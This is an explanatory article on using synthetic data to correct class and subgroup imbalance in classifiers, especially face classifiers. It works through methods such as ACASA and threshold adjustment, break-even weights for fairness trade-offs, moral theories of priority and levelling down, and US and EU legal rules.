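If a training set has 9,000 examples of a common class and 1,000 of a rare one, giving both classes equal weight takes 8,000 synthetic examples of the rare class. Giving the common class 75% of the weight takes 2,000, and giving it 90% takes none. Equal weight suits a balanced test set, while 90% suits overall accuracy when common examples outnumber rare ones nine to one in deployment.

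Flawed images change the best number again. Near the best balanced classifier, a surplus of common examples pulls the classifier's weights in one direction, and generator error pulls them in another. Ma and Zhang show that if both pulls lie along the same line, the number that cancels them is

$$m=\frac{n_0-n_1}{1-2r},$$

where $r$, which must be below one half, is the strength of the generator's pull relative to that of the surplus. If the flawed images act like still more examples of the common class, $r$ is positive and the developer needs more than full balancing. If they pull the other way, $r$ is negative and fewer are enough.

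In one of their examples, the common class is centred on 0 and the rare class on 1, but the generator centres its examples on 0.5. The right number of synthetic examples is then four times what full balancing would add. With full balancing, some error remains however much data the developer collects. If the generator overshot to 1.5, the right number would be 0.8 times the balancing number. When the generator's error lies in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, no number of images cancels it. With faces, such an error might be studio lighting in every generated picture of a blond man.

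### When more images stop helping

Unequal class sizes in the training data sometimes do no harm. Suppose the distributions of two classes mirror each other, and a simple classifier's boundary must pass through the midpoint between them. The classifier can then learn the same boundary from examples of either class, so generated examples can only add their own errors.

Ma and Zhang simulated this case with 100 rare and 2,000 common examples. One of the generators they tested was SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It picks a rare example $x$, finds a similar example $x'$ of the same class, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

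$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u\,(x'-x),\qquad 0\le u\le 1.$$

If two people in a table are aged 30 and 40 and $u$ is 0.3, the invented person is 33. Applying the formula to the pixels of two photographs would give something like a double exposure, so a developer working with faces would have to interpolate between latent vectors instead. In the simulation, only examples drawn from the true distribution improved the classifier. SMOTE and the other realistic generators did not, and usually made it worse as the number of examples grew.

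Face data are rarely so symmetric. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on CelebA got fewer than half of the blond men right, so imbalance clearly does harm there. But developers can't observe $r$ or the degree of symmetry, so Ma and Zhang recommend tuning the number of synthetic images. Their method, validation-tuned synthetic size, trains a classifier with each of several multiples of the balancing number and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out real data, with both classes weighted equally.

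They tested it on records of 50,857 hospital admissions, predicting death, sepsis and septic shock. The best multiple was below 1, near 1 or above 1, depending on the outcome and the generator. For deaths, with a support vector machine as the classifier, it was often 0.4 to 0.6, or roughly 16,000 to 24,000 synthetic patients instead of 39,279. The tuned number performed about as well as the best multiple in each case.

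Adding more synthetic data can keep helping over a wide range. *Synthetic Oversampling* (Nakada, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added between 400 and 3,600 synthetic samples to every group. The loss kept falling throughout that range, though it stayed above the loss with the full set of real data. CAT's curve for sex classification, by contrast, had mostly flattened by the time men and women were equal in number.

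An older experiment on CelebA suggests that variety can matter more than equal numbers. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) tested g-SMOTE, a version of SMOTE for faces, with and without a sampling scheme that favours the worst-served group. Without the scheme, g-SMOTE could improve accuracy for every group, and accuracy for the worst-served group was only slightly lower than with the scheme. However, the true positive rate fell as accuracy rose, so a developer tuning for recall might have rejected the same images.

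### A search with a limit on accuracy loss

Tuning a single number is not enough when there are four cells, and a loss that weights everything equally puts no limit on how far overall accuracy can fall in deployment. Ma and colleagues designed ACASA, short for Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation, for this situation. It works as follows:

1. The developer sets the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and the smallest improvement in the recall gap that justifies another round.
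2. The program divides the real data into several parts, called folds, and holds out each in turn. It trains the generators and the classifier on the remaining folds, adds synthetic examples only to those, and tests on the held-out one.
3. It measures average accuracy and the recall gap with no synthetic examples. This is the baseline for the accuracy limit.
4. It tries changing one cell at a time, adding or removing a set number of synthetic examples, and repeats the training and testing for each change.
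5. It discards every change that breaks the accuracy limit. Among the rest, it keeps the one with the smallest recall gap, if the improvement is large enough, and starts another round from there.
6. If no single change qualifies, it tries nearby combinations, which may alter several cells at once. If that fails too, it stops.
7. It retrains the generators on all the real data and trains the final classifier with the chosen numbers.

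The generators must not use the held-out data, because they could reproduce its features in the training examples and make the test too easy. The accuracy limit is always set relative to the original baseline, so small losses can't accumulate from round to round.

The following round uses invented numbers. A smile detector has 10,000 real photographs: 4,000 in A+, 4,000 in A−, 500 in B+ and 1,500 in B−. The developer allows a loss of 1 point of accuracy and requires the gap to narrow by at least 0.5 points per round. Full balancing would add 3,500 images to B+ and 2,500 to B−. The search instead starts from nothing and tries these changes:

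| Images added | Recall, A | Recall, B | Recall gap | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 70.0 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 |
| 1,000 to A+ | 94.0 | 71.0 | 23.0 | 91.2 | 86.8 |
| 1,000 to A− | 90.0 | 66.0 | 24.0 | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| 1,000 to B+ | 93.0 | 82.0 | 11.0 | 91.1 | 88.6 |
| 2,000 to B+ | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.5 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| 1,000 to B− | 91.5 | 65.0 | 26.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 |

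Adding 2,000 images to B+ narrows the gap most, but it lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, mainly because the classifier labels many unsmiling faces as smiling. The program discards this option and keeps the one that adds 1,000 images, which halves the gap and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. In the next round it might try adding images to B− as well, to reduce the false positives. If the best allowed change narrowed the gap only from 11.0 to 10.7, the program would try nearby combinations and then stop.

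The mix of the held-out data affects which additions the limit excludes. In the last column, where the cells are weighted equally, adding 2,000 images to B+ raises accuracy by 0.8 points, so the limit would not exclude it. Ma and colleagues point out that reweighting the held-out data in this way changes the measured error but not the recall gap. If the limit is meant to protect accuracy in use, the held-out data should have the same mix as the data in deployment.

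### Results on simulated data

Ma and colleagues tested ACASA on simulated tables of numbers, not on faces. The training data had 2,000 examples in A+, 3,000 in A−, 1,000 in B+ and 3,000 in B−. The accuracy limit was 1 point and the smallest worthwhile improvement in the gap was 0.3 points. The results are averages over 200 runs. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

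| Method | Recall gap | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| ACASA, reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |

Accuracy rises by more than 13 points with SMOTE because the test set was balanced, with 5,000 examples in each cell. The training data had twice as many negatives as positives, so a classifier that always answered "negative" would be right 67% of the time on that mix but only 50% of the time on the test. A classifier trained on the raw data favours negative answers for the same reason, which greatly lowers its accuracy on the balanced test. SMOTE would not necessarily improve accuracy in a population like the training data, where the limit kept ACASA's measured loss to at most 1 point.

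Compared with full balancing, ACASA with SMOTE narrowed the gap by a further 6.9 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The amount of extra weight given to each group mattered more than its source, since even ACASA with reweighting had a smaller gap than full balancing with SMOTE. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, ACASA also left a smaller average recall gap between men and women than full balancing, whether it used reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model.

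The search would take much more computation with a face classifier. With the simulation's settings, the final search of nearby combinations can require hundreds of training runs, which are quick for logistic regression on 15 numbers but slow for a deep network. A developer could keep the encoder frozen and refit only the last layer in each trial, though the best amounts for the last layer may not be the best for the whole network.

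Rare cells also make the measurements noisy. If a developer divided CelebA's training photographs into three folds, each would hold about 460 blond men, and a recall near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.3 points in each fold. Averaging over the folds would reduce that to 1.3 points, still well above the search's minimum improvement of 0.3 points. Testing every option on the same photographs removes some of the noise, but the search could still select an option because of chance differences.

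A more basic weakness is that a search for the smallest recall gap can favour a classifier that narrows the gap by lowering recall instead of raising it. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, the gap under raw training shrank at the most extreme imbalance because the classifier was missing positives in both groups. An overall accuracy limit restricts such losses but does not rule them out. To rule them out, a developer can also discard any change that lowers a group's recall by more than a set amount.

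### Changing the mix during training

ACASA trains a new classifier for every combination it tries. *Dr-Fairness* (Roh, Nie and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts the mix of images while training a single classifier. It separately controls how often it samples each group and how often it samples real or generated images.

The method solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is the usual task of finding network weights that fit the training images in the current mix. The outer problem is to find the mix that produces the network with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. Solving the inner problem again for every possible mix would take far too long, so Roh and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to approximate how a small change in the mix would change the trained weights. The program can then adjust the mix during training.

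Roh and colleagues report better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods had achieved by 2023 on CelebA and on a set of ImageNet pictures of people. They argue that equal amounts of data are not optimal because some groups are harder to learn and some have worse generated images. Their method relied less on generated images when they were poor, an adjustment that full balancing does not make.

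### Separate thresholds after retraining

A developer can also narrow a recall gap by giving each group its own threshold. Ma and colleagues set aside part of the training data for calibration and trained on the rest plus synthetic examples. They then chose the group thresholds that gave the fewest errors on the calibration data while keeping the recall gap below a set limit. At similar gaps, classifiers trained with ACASA were generally more accurate than those trained with full balancing.

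Retraining the classifier before adjusting the thresholds leaves a smaller gap for the thresholds to correct. Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to close the gap completely by lowering group B's threshold.

| | B's recall | B's false positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70% → 92% | 8% → 30% | 91.3% → 89.1% |
| After adding 1,000 images to B+ | 82% → 93% | 12% → 22% | 91.1% → 90.2% |

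Adjusting thresholds alone lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. Combining this with retraining reduces the loss to about 1.2 points, which is still over the 1-point limit, so the developer would have to accept either a small remaining gap between groups or a loss above the limit.

Adjusting the decision threshold may sometimes be enough, without any synthetic images. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) examines scores such as AUROC and the best F1 that any threshold can achieve. When a classifier is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, synthetic data can't fundamentally improve these scores beyond reducing small-sample noise, and generator error may lower them. When the classifier is too simple for the data, changing the class balance can correct how it ranks examples, which no single threshold can do. In ACASA's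 simulation, AUROC rose from 0.771 to 0.821, which is an improvement of this second kind, or at least more than a shifted threshold could produce.

*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that separate thresholds gave 1.5% to 4% higher balanced accuracy than training with SMOTE or CT-GAN, a GAN for tabular data, and also improved the worst-served group's result. With faces, as with Hardt and colleagues' method, the program needs each person's group label when it is in use. If a second classifier predicts the group from the photograph, its mistakes give people the wrong threshold, and they may be most frequent for the groups the thresholds are meant to help. Synthetic training images require group labels only during development.

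### Fixing the allowed loss in advance

An accuracy limit has to specify the score, the mix of people and the baseline. In the invented example, adding 1,000 images to B+ lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points and leaves overall F1 at 90.3%. Overall recall rises by 2.2 points, but precision falls by the same amount, from 91.0% to 88.8%. The change is therefore within a 1-point limit on accuracy or F1 but exceeds one on precision. The limit should apply to precision if false alarms are the main concern in use.

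A one-point limit on lost accuracy can also be loose, since on CelebA's test set it allows about 200 additional errors, more than the number of blond men in the set. Among the diffusion experiments, Zhao and colleagues' smile detector would have met this limit, with a loss of 0.7 points against its main baseline. Basu and colleagues' hair-colour classifier lost 6.5 points and would not have met it.

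The developer should decide all this before seeing any test results. Otherwise the developer can set the limit just above the accuracy that a favoured classifier lost, and the limit then restricts nothing. Choosing among many versions by their test results can also mislead, because a version may look fairer by chance. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall gap of 15 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 9 points. Versions tested on the same photographs have related errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

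ACASA's held-out folds have the same problem, because the program uses them to choose the amounts. The developer therefore needs a third set of real photographs that isn't used to train the generators, choose the amounts or set the thresholds. If the chosen classifier loses 0.8 points on that set with a standard error of 0.2, the true loss could be as high as 1.2. A developer who can't accept a loss of more than 1 point should require that upper figure to be below 1. In this case, the developer would need to add fewer images or use better ones, then test the new version on fresh photographs.

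## Whether a small overall loss is worth a large subgroup gain

Experiments can measure how many errors a retrained classifier adds in one group and removes in another, but a developer can't decide from those counts alone whether to accept the trade. The decision also depends on which group's errors matter more, what the errors lead to, and whether anyone should be using the classifier at all.

### The break-even weight

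In the worked example with two groups, retraining lowers overall accuracy and overall F1 by 0.6 points each. Errors rise from 450 to 585 among group A's 9,000 members and fall from 200 to 125 among group B's 1,000. That is 135 more errors in group A and 75 fewer in group B, a net increase of 60.

If every error counts equally, the developer should keep the original classifier. If an error in group B counts $w$ times as much as one in group A, retraining breaks even when $75w=135$, so judged on errors alone, it is worthwhile only if $w$ is at least 1.8.

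Papers rarely publish these counts, but three figures are enough to work out the break-even weight. Let $L$ be the loss in overall accuracy and $G$ the group's gain, both in points, and let $s$ be the group's share of the test set. For every 100 test images, the group gains $sG$ correct answers, so everyone else must have lost $sG+L$. The ratio of the two is

$$w^*=1+\frac{L}{sG}.$$

In the worked example, this gives 1 + 0.6/(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.8. For Basu and colleagues' hair-colour classifier, pooling their averages over all test images gives about 21. A developer would have to believe that mislabelling one blond man's hair is as bad as mislabelling the hair of 21 other people, which is hard to justify.

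Much of that weight comes from the rarity of blond men. If group B in the worked example made up 1% of the people instead of 10%, and each group's error rate changed by the same amount as before, the break-even weight would be 19.8. If group B made up one sixth of the people, it would be 1. Counting total errors therefore tends to favor the larger group, even when each member of the small group benefits a great deal.

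### Four premises

The argument for accepting the loss has four premises:

1. The overall score hides who bears the errors.
2. Errors borne by the worse-served group weigh more.
3. The gain measured in tests carries over to use.
4. No cheaper remedy gives the same gain.

The original classifier is 93.5% accurate overall, even though it has a 20% error rate in group B. Defenders of the overall score can argue that it counts every person once, which is a kind of equal treatment, and that giving one group extra weight counts some people more than others. But counting each error once is also a moral choice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that a program that always answers "no cancer" is over 99% accurate for a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, yet it is useless. Their example is a good reason to look at each group's errors,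 but it doesn't show how to weigh them.

The hardest premise to defend is that errors in group B should get extra weight. A woman in group A whom the classifier calls a man has suffered the same mistake as a woman in group B, and her group's higher average accuracy doesn't help her. Anyone who supports the extra weight has to explain why her error should count for less.

One answer is that people in group B are misclassified more often. Over 20 classifications by such classifiers, a person in group A would expect one error and a person in group B would expect four. After retraining, they would expect 1.3 and 2.5. If the weight of an error is proportional to how often the person is misclassified, an error in B weighs 4 times as much as one in A before retraining and 1.9 times as much afterwards, and both figures are above 1.8.

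This reply assumes that errors fall on different people each time. If the classifier always fails on the same faces, the 585 people misclassified in group A are as badly off as the 125 in group B. The higher weight would then need another justification, such as that other systems also fail people in group B, or that the mistake repeats a familiar insult. A developer with several photographs of each person could check how often the classifier fails on the same people.

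The better-served group may not be an advantaged one. In BalancedFace, the women for whom accuracy fell included some East Asian women. Bahiru and colleagues call their trade-off "not only acceptable but preferable" in government services, healthcare and identity verification, but they don't specify how much the errors on each side should count.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether the gain carries over to use. Synthetic faces have raised scores on one collection and lowered them on another, and tests of rare cells are small. In the worked example, the 75 errors removed in group B have a standard error of at least 8.7, so the true figure could easily be between 58 and 92. That puts the break-even weight between 1.5 and 2.3, even if the loss in group A is exactly 135. If the gain in use is only half as large, the weight doubles from 1.8 to 3.6. Supporters can fairly reply that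 the overall loss is also uncertain, and that testing on photographs from the place of use would reduce both uncertainties.

A remedy that loses less overall accuracy has often been available. On ordinary CelebA, Group-DRO raised accuracy for blond men more than the synthetic images did, with a break-even weight of about 6 instead of 21. In the worked example, a developer could also run the original classifier on group A and the retrained one on group B, which would give 575 errors, fewer than either classifier alone. But the program would have to know each person's group, perhaps by inferring race from the face, which raises its own objections. And Group-DRO failed when the training data contained almost no blond men. The case for synthetic images is therefore strongest when there are almost no real photographs of a group and the program won't know which group each person belongs to.

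### How moral views rank the classifiers

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) opens with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city where the second child would get special treatment or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The suburb would benefit the first child substantially more than the city would benefit the second, but Nagel thinks helping the second child is more urgent. Parfit (1997) notes that for utilitarians, only the size of the benefits matters.

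In both Nagel's case and the worked example, the larger total benefit would come from favouring the better-off side. But in Nagel's case the healthy child also gains more as an individual. In the example, retraining lowers the error risk of each person in group B by 7.5 points and raises that of each person in group A by 1.5, so each person in B gains five times as much as each person in A loses. A's total loss is larger only because A has nine times as many people. Someone who sides with Nagel therefore has even more reason to favour the retrained classifier.

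The table adds the randomised version of the classifier, which satisfies equalized odds by lowering group A's results to those of group B.

| | Original | Retrained | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A | 450 | 585 | 1,800 |
| Errors in group B | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| Total errors | 650 | 710 | 2,000 |
| Difference in error rates | 15 points | 6 points | 0 points |

The original classifier is best on a *total-error view*. The *priority view*, as Parfit describes it, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, the retrained classifier is better if benefits to the worse-off group get a weight above 1.8, and the randomised classifier is never the better choice, because it helps nobody.

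Under a *worst-group view*, the best classifier is the one whose highest group error rate is lowest, which is also the retrained classifier. Taken strictly, though, this view ranks the original and randomised classifiers as equal, because the highest group error rate is 20% in both. It would also allow group A's errors to rise from 585 to about 1,100 to prevent one more error in group B, a trade few people would accept.

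Under a *minimum-standard view*, the developer first checks whether every group gets an acceptable result. Suppose the standard is a recall of 0.80. Only the retrained classifier meets it, with recalls of 0.93 and 0.85. If the standard were 0.65, all three classifiers would pass, and the developer could choose the original, which makes the fewest errors. If it were 0.90, none would pass, and the developer shouldn't release any of them. The choice therefore depends on the exact standard, even though a group at 0.79 is hardly worse served than one at 0.80.

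In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects that the priority view can favour small benefits for people who are already well off over substantial benefits for others. A minimum standard avoids this problem. If a classifier found 99.8% of positives in one group and 99.9% in another, the priority view would still give extra weight to the first group's errors, while both groups could meet a minimum standard.

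### Levelling down

Someone who cares only about equality would choose the randomised classifier, which is the point of the *levelling-down objection*. According to Parfit, if inequality is bad in itself, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than one where some people are better off. Most people find that hard to accept. The randomised classifier adds 1,350 errors in group A and removes none in group B, so it is hard to say what is good about it.

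Many egalitarians also value welfare, so they can say that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this doesn't answer the objection, because a theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. If nothing about levelling down is good, a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken, even if its overall verdict is right. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. They might deny, for instance, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

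A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, since neither side recommends the randomised classifier. The practical danger is that researchers measure fairness only by the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because methods built on such a measure can only aim to shrink the gap.

They are concerned with losses that are not causally linked to another group's gain. By that standard, the randomised classifier is a clear case of levelling down. The retrained classifier levels down only to the extent that group B could have made the same gain with fewer than 135 extra errors in group A. If a different mix of synthetic images would have given group B the same results with 100 extra errors in group A, the other 35 were unnecessary.

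Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people arbitrarily where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and shows a lack of equal concern for those affected. They also argue that it defeats the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged people, and that it conflicts with many theories of justice, including versions of egalitarianism that value other things besides equality. They propose instead *minimum rate constraints*, which set a minimum acceptable rate, such as a minimum recall, for every group. A developer can meet such a constraint only by raising the rate for groups that fall below it.

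### Fairness methods that harmed both groups

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested several existing fairness methods on 13 CelebA face attributes, with men and women as the groups. The methods included showing rare images more often, penalizing the gap between groups during training, and adding pairs of GAN faces as Ramaswamy and colleagues had done. All of these methods lowered accuracy for both men and women, and they narrowed the gap because the better-served group lost more.

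The explanation starts from what makes a group's error rate high. Zietlow and colleagues divide the expected error into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (how badly the classifier fits even with typical training data) and variance $V$ (the extra error from learning on one particular set of photographs). A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, and each photograph has only one recorded label, so in their analysis the noise and bias nearly vanish. The gap between groups is then

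$$\bigl|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\bigr|\approx|V_A-V_B|.$$

A rule that equalises groups' errors on the training photographs has almost no difference left to remove. It can still disrupt training and make the classifier less accurate, which also narrows the gap between groups, because a classifier that answers at random has the same recall in every group. More varied images of the worse-served group should reduce the classifier's variance on that group, which directly improves its results there.

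Zietlow and colleagues tested this with g-SMOTE, which generates faces from random points between the latent vectors of several similar photographs with the same label. The adaptive version generates more images of whichever group the classifier handles worst in held-out photographs. The figures below are means over 32 attributes.

| Groups and training photographs | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Recall gap |
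|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 | None | 89.41 | 85.68 | 23.18 |
| | g-SMOTE | 89.58 | 85.91 | 24.65 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 89.57 | 85.93 | 25.00 |
| Four cells, 160,000 | None | 87.37 | 61.74 | 21.99 |
| | g-SMOTE | 87.27 | 61.84 | 21.91 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.77 | 68.06 | 12.27 |

When the groups were men and women, adding synthetic faces raised overall and worst-group accuracy by only about 0.2 points, but the recall gap between the groups widened. A developer who judged by that gap would have rejected the synthetic faces and chosen a method that made both groups worse off. Gains this small are better evidence that accuracy did not have to fall than that the images were worth making.

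When the groups were the four cells, the adaptive version raised accuracy in the worst cell by 6.3 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. If the worst cell held 20% of the test images, a correct classification there would have to count about 2.3 times as much as one elsewhere for the gain to offset the loss. If the cell held 5%, a correct classification there would have to count about 6 times as much. These figures are rough because the published means combine attributes with very different cells.

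Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its error rate on the worst-served group. If that rate is too high, they recommend collecting more data for that group instead of releasing the classifier. They advise against using the worst group's recall by itself, because a classifier that always predicts positive has 100% recall.

### Three uses

An error count treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let $r$ be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In the worked example, group A gets 90 more misses and 45 more false alarms, and group B gets 75 fewer misses. The break-even weight becomes

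$$w^*=\frac{90+45r}{75}=1.2+0.6r.$$

If all errors are weighted equally, this is again 1.8. It can't fall below 1.2, because group A's extra misses alone outnumber the misses group B avoids.

*Photo sorting* is the mildest use. Suppose an app collects the photographs of women in an album. A wrong photograph takes a moment to remove, while a missing one may go unnoticed, so $r$ might be 0.5 and the break-even weight 1.5. But the overall count may be the wrong measure, because most albums show the same few families and friends. The error rate would fall from 20% to 12.5% for someone whose album contains mainly group B, and rise from 5% to 6.5% for someone whose album contains mainly group A. Calling a woman a man can also be insulting, which a missing photograph is not, particularly if it keeps happening to women of one race. The trade seems reasonable here, and letting users correct the labels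 would make the remaining errors less serious.

With *driver monitoring*, a miss can be fatal. Suppose a camera checks whether a driver's eyes are closed, which is true in 1% of checks, and that retraining changes recall and false positive rates as in the worked example. In a million checks, 900,000 of them on drivers from group A, A would have 180 more misses and 8,910 more false alarms, and B would have 150 fewer misses. The break-even weight is then

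$$w^*=\frac{180+8{,}910\,r}{150}=1.2+59.4r.$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the weight is 1.26. If it is only 10 times as bad, the weight is 7.1, because open eyes are much more common than closed ones. Frequent false alarms may also lead drivers to ignore the warning or switch it off, which would make some correct detections as useless as misses.

A minimum standard suits this use better than any weighting of the groups' errors. A system that misses 30% of dangerous moments for one group is a poor safety device for that group, however well it works for others. The retrained version still misses 15%, so the developer might reasonably release neither version and look for a better camera or more data. Retraining also raises the miss rate for drivers in group A from 5% to 7%, and they have a strong claim to keep the protection they already had.

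In police searches, higher recall may not benefit the people the classifier finds. Suppose a witness saw a woman, and police use the classifier to pick out women from 10,000 photographs. Almost everyone in the results is innocent. Before retraining, the results include 400 people from group B and 4,500 from group A. Afterwards, they include 475 and 4,455. Retraining has narrowed the recall gap, but it has also put 75 more people from group B under suspicion.

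The formula for $w^*$ fails here because it counts each of those 75 as a benefit to group B. If the classifier finds the right woman, the benefit goes mostly to the victim and the public. The people in the photographs would benefit more from fewer false alarms, but retraining doesn't reduce these for group B, where 50 of the 500 men are still wrongly included. In group A, it raises the number of men wrongly included from 225 to 270. For this use, retraining looks like a bad trade unless the police have a strong reason to think the original classifier was missing offenders in group B.

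### Surveillance and the case against classifying at all

The police example illustrates a more general objection. Members of a group may be harder to track if a system works badly on them, and better accuracy removes that protection. Should a developer then leave the errors in place?

Errors don't reliably protect people, because false alarms also put innocent people under suspicion. In NIST's tests of identity searches, one algorithm gave far more false alarms for East Asian women than for East European men, and a lower false alarm rate would directly help those women. The objection is therefore strongest against higher recall and weakest against fewer false alarms. It still has some force in the second case, because a more accurate system may be used more often. If the false alarm rate halves and the police run three times as many searches, 50% more innocent people are flagged. The number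 of searches is a matter for law and policy, not for the choice of training images.

Another objection is that nobody should classify gender or race from faces. A photograph shows how a person looks, which may differ from how they identify. The categories can also leave people out. Bahiru and colleagues included "other" among the genders in their audit but had too little data to include it in BalancedFace. A classifier that can only answer "man" or "woman" will be wrong about everyone who is neither, however many images of men and women are added to its training data.

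A developer can reply that some uses don't decide anything about an individual, such as checking whether a collection of photographs is balanced. Without some record of race and gender, nobody could have measured the gaps that synthetic images are meant to close. This is a good argument for using group labels in an audit, preferably supplied by the people themselves, but a weaker one for guessing the race or gender of strangers.

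If this objection holds for a given use, the break-even weight no longer matters, because comparing two classifiers leaves out the option of using neither. *A mulching proposal*, a 2019 satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, makes a similar point by improving an algorithm for turning old people into slurry. Making such a system fairer would not make it acceptable. The objection is weak against a hair-colour classifier in a photo app but much stronger against one that guesses a person's race for the police.

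### What the law asks

The four-fifths rule in the United States compares groups' *selection rates* (the proportion of applicants hired or promoted), not their error rates. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, and a program selects exactly the qualified people from group A but picks half of group B at random. The selection rates are equal, so the program passes with a ratio of 1, even though it makes no errors in group A and is wrong about half the people in group B. The rule doesn't determine whether to accept a small overall loss in a face classifier, and it is relevant only if an employer uses the classifier to choose people.

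The rule's official status is also weakening. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The federal personnel office removed its references to the guidelines, effective 31 July.

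The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's proposal to drop the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, Law360 reports. The National Law Review gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect, and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The commission's agenda is a statement of intent and does not change existing law, according to the law firm Ogletree.

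The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with training data. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, a copy of the 2024 text, requires developers of high-risk systems to assess whether they have enough suitable data and to check it for harmful biases. The high-risk uses listed in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) include remote identification of people by their faces and systems that categorise people by sensitive or protected attributes. A gender classifier could fall in the second group.

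These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems they were already using.

The amendment also added Article 4a, which is directly relevant to synthetic faces. Data about race are among the *special categories* that EU law protects most strictly. Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if they can't do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected. Developers and users of other AI systems may do the same under similar conditions, but the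 article doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

A developer who wants to train on real faces labelled by race may therefore have to explain why synthetic faces are not good enough. Using real, labelled photographs is easier to justify for testing, because synthetic faces are a poor substitute there.

The EU bans some classifiers regardless of their accuracy. DATUREX's *Recital 30* (2024), a copy of the AI Act's explanatory text, says the ban on certain biometric systems should cover those that infer a person's race from the face. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image collections, such as sorting by hair or eye colour, including for police work. *Article 5* (2024) bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That exception could matter for expression classifiers that monitor professional drivers.

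The Act also restricts police use of live face identification in public places. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the permitted purposes include preventing a specific and imminent threat to life and finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

None of these rules sets a maximum gap between groups or specifies how much overall accuracy a developer may give up to narrow that gap. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias and take steps against it, but they must choose the weight or the minimum standard themselves.
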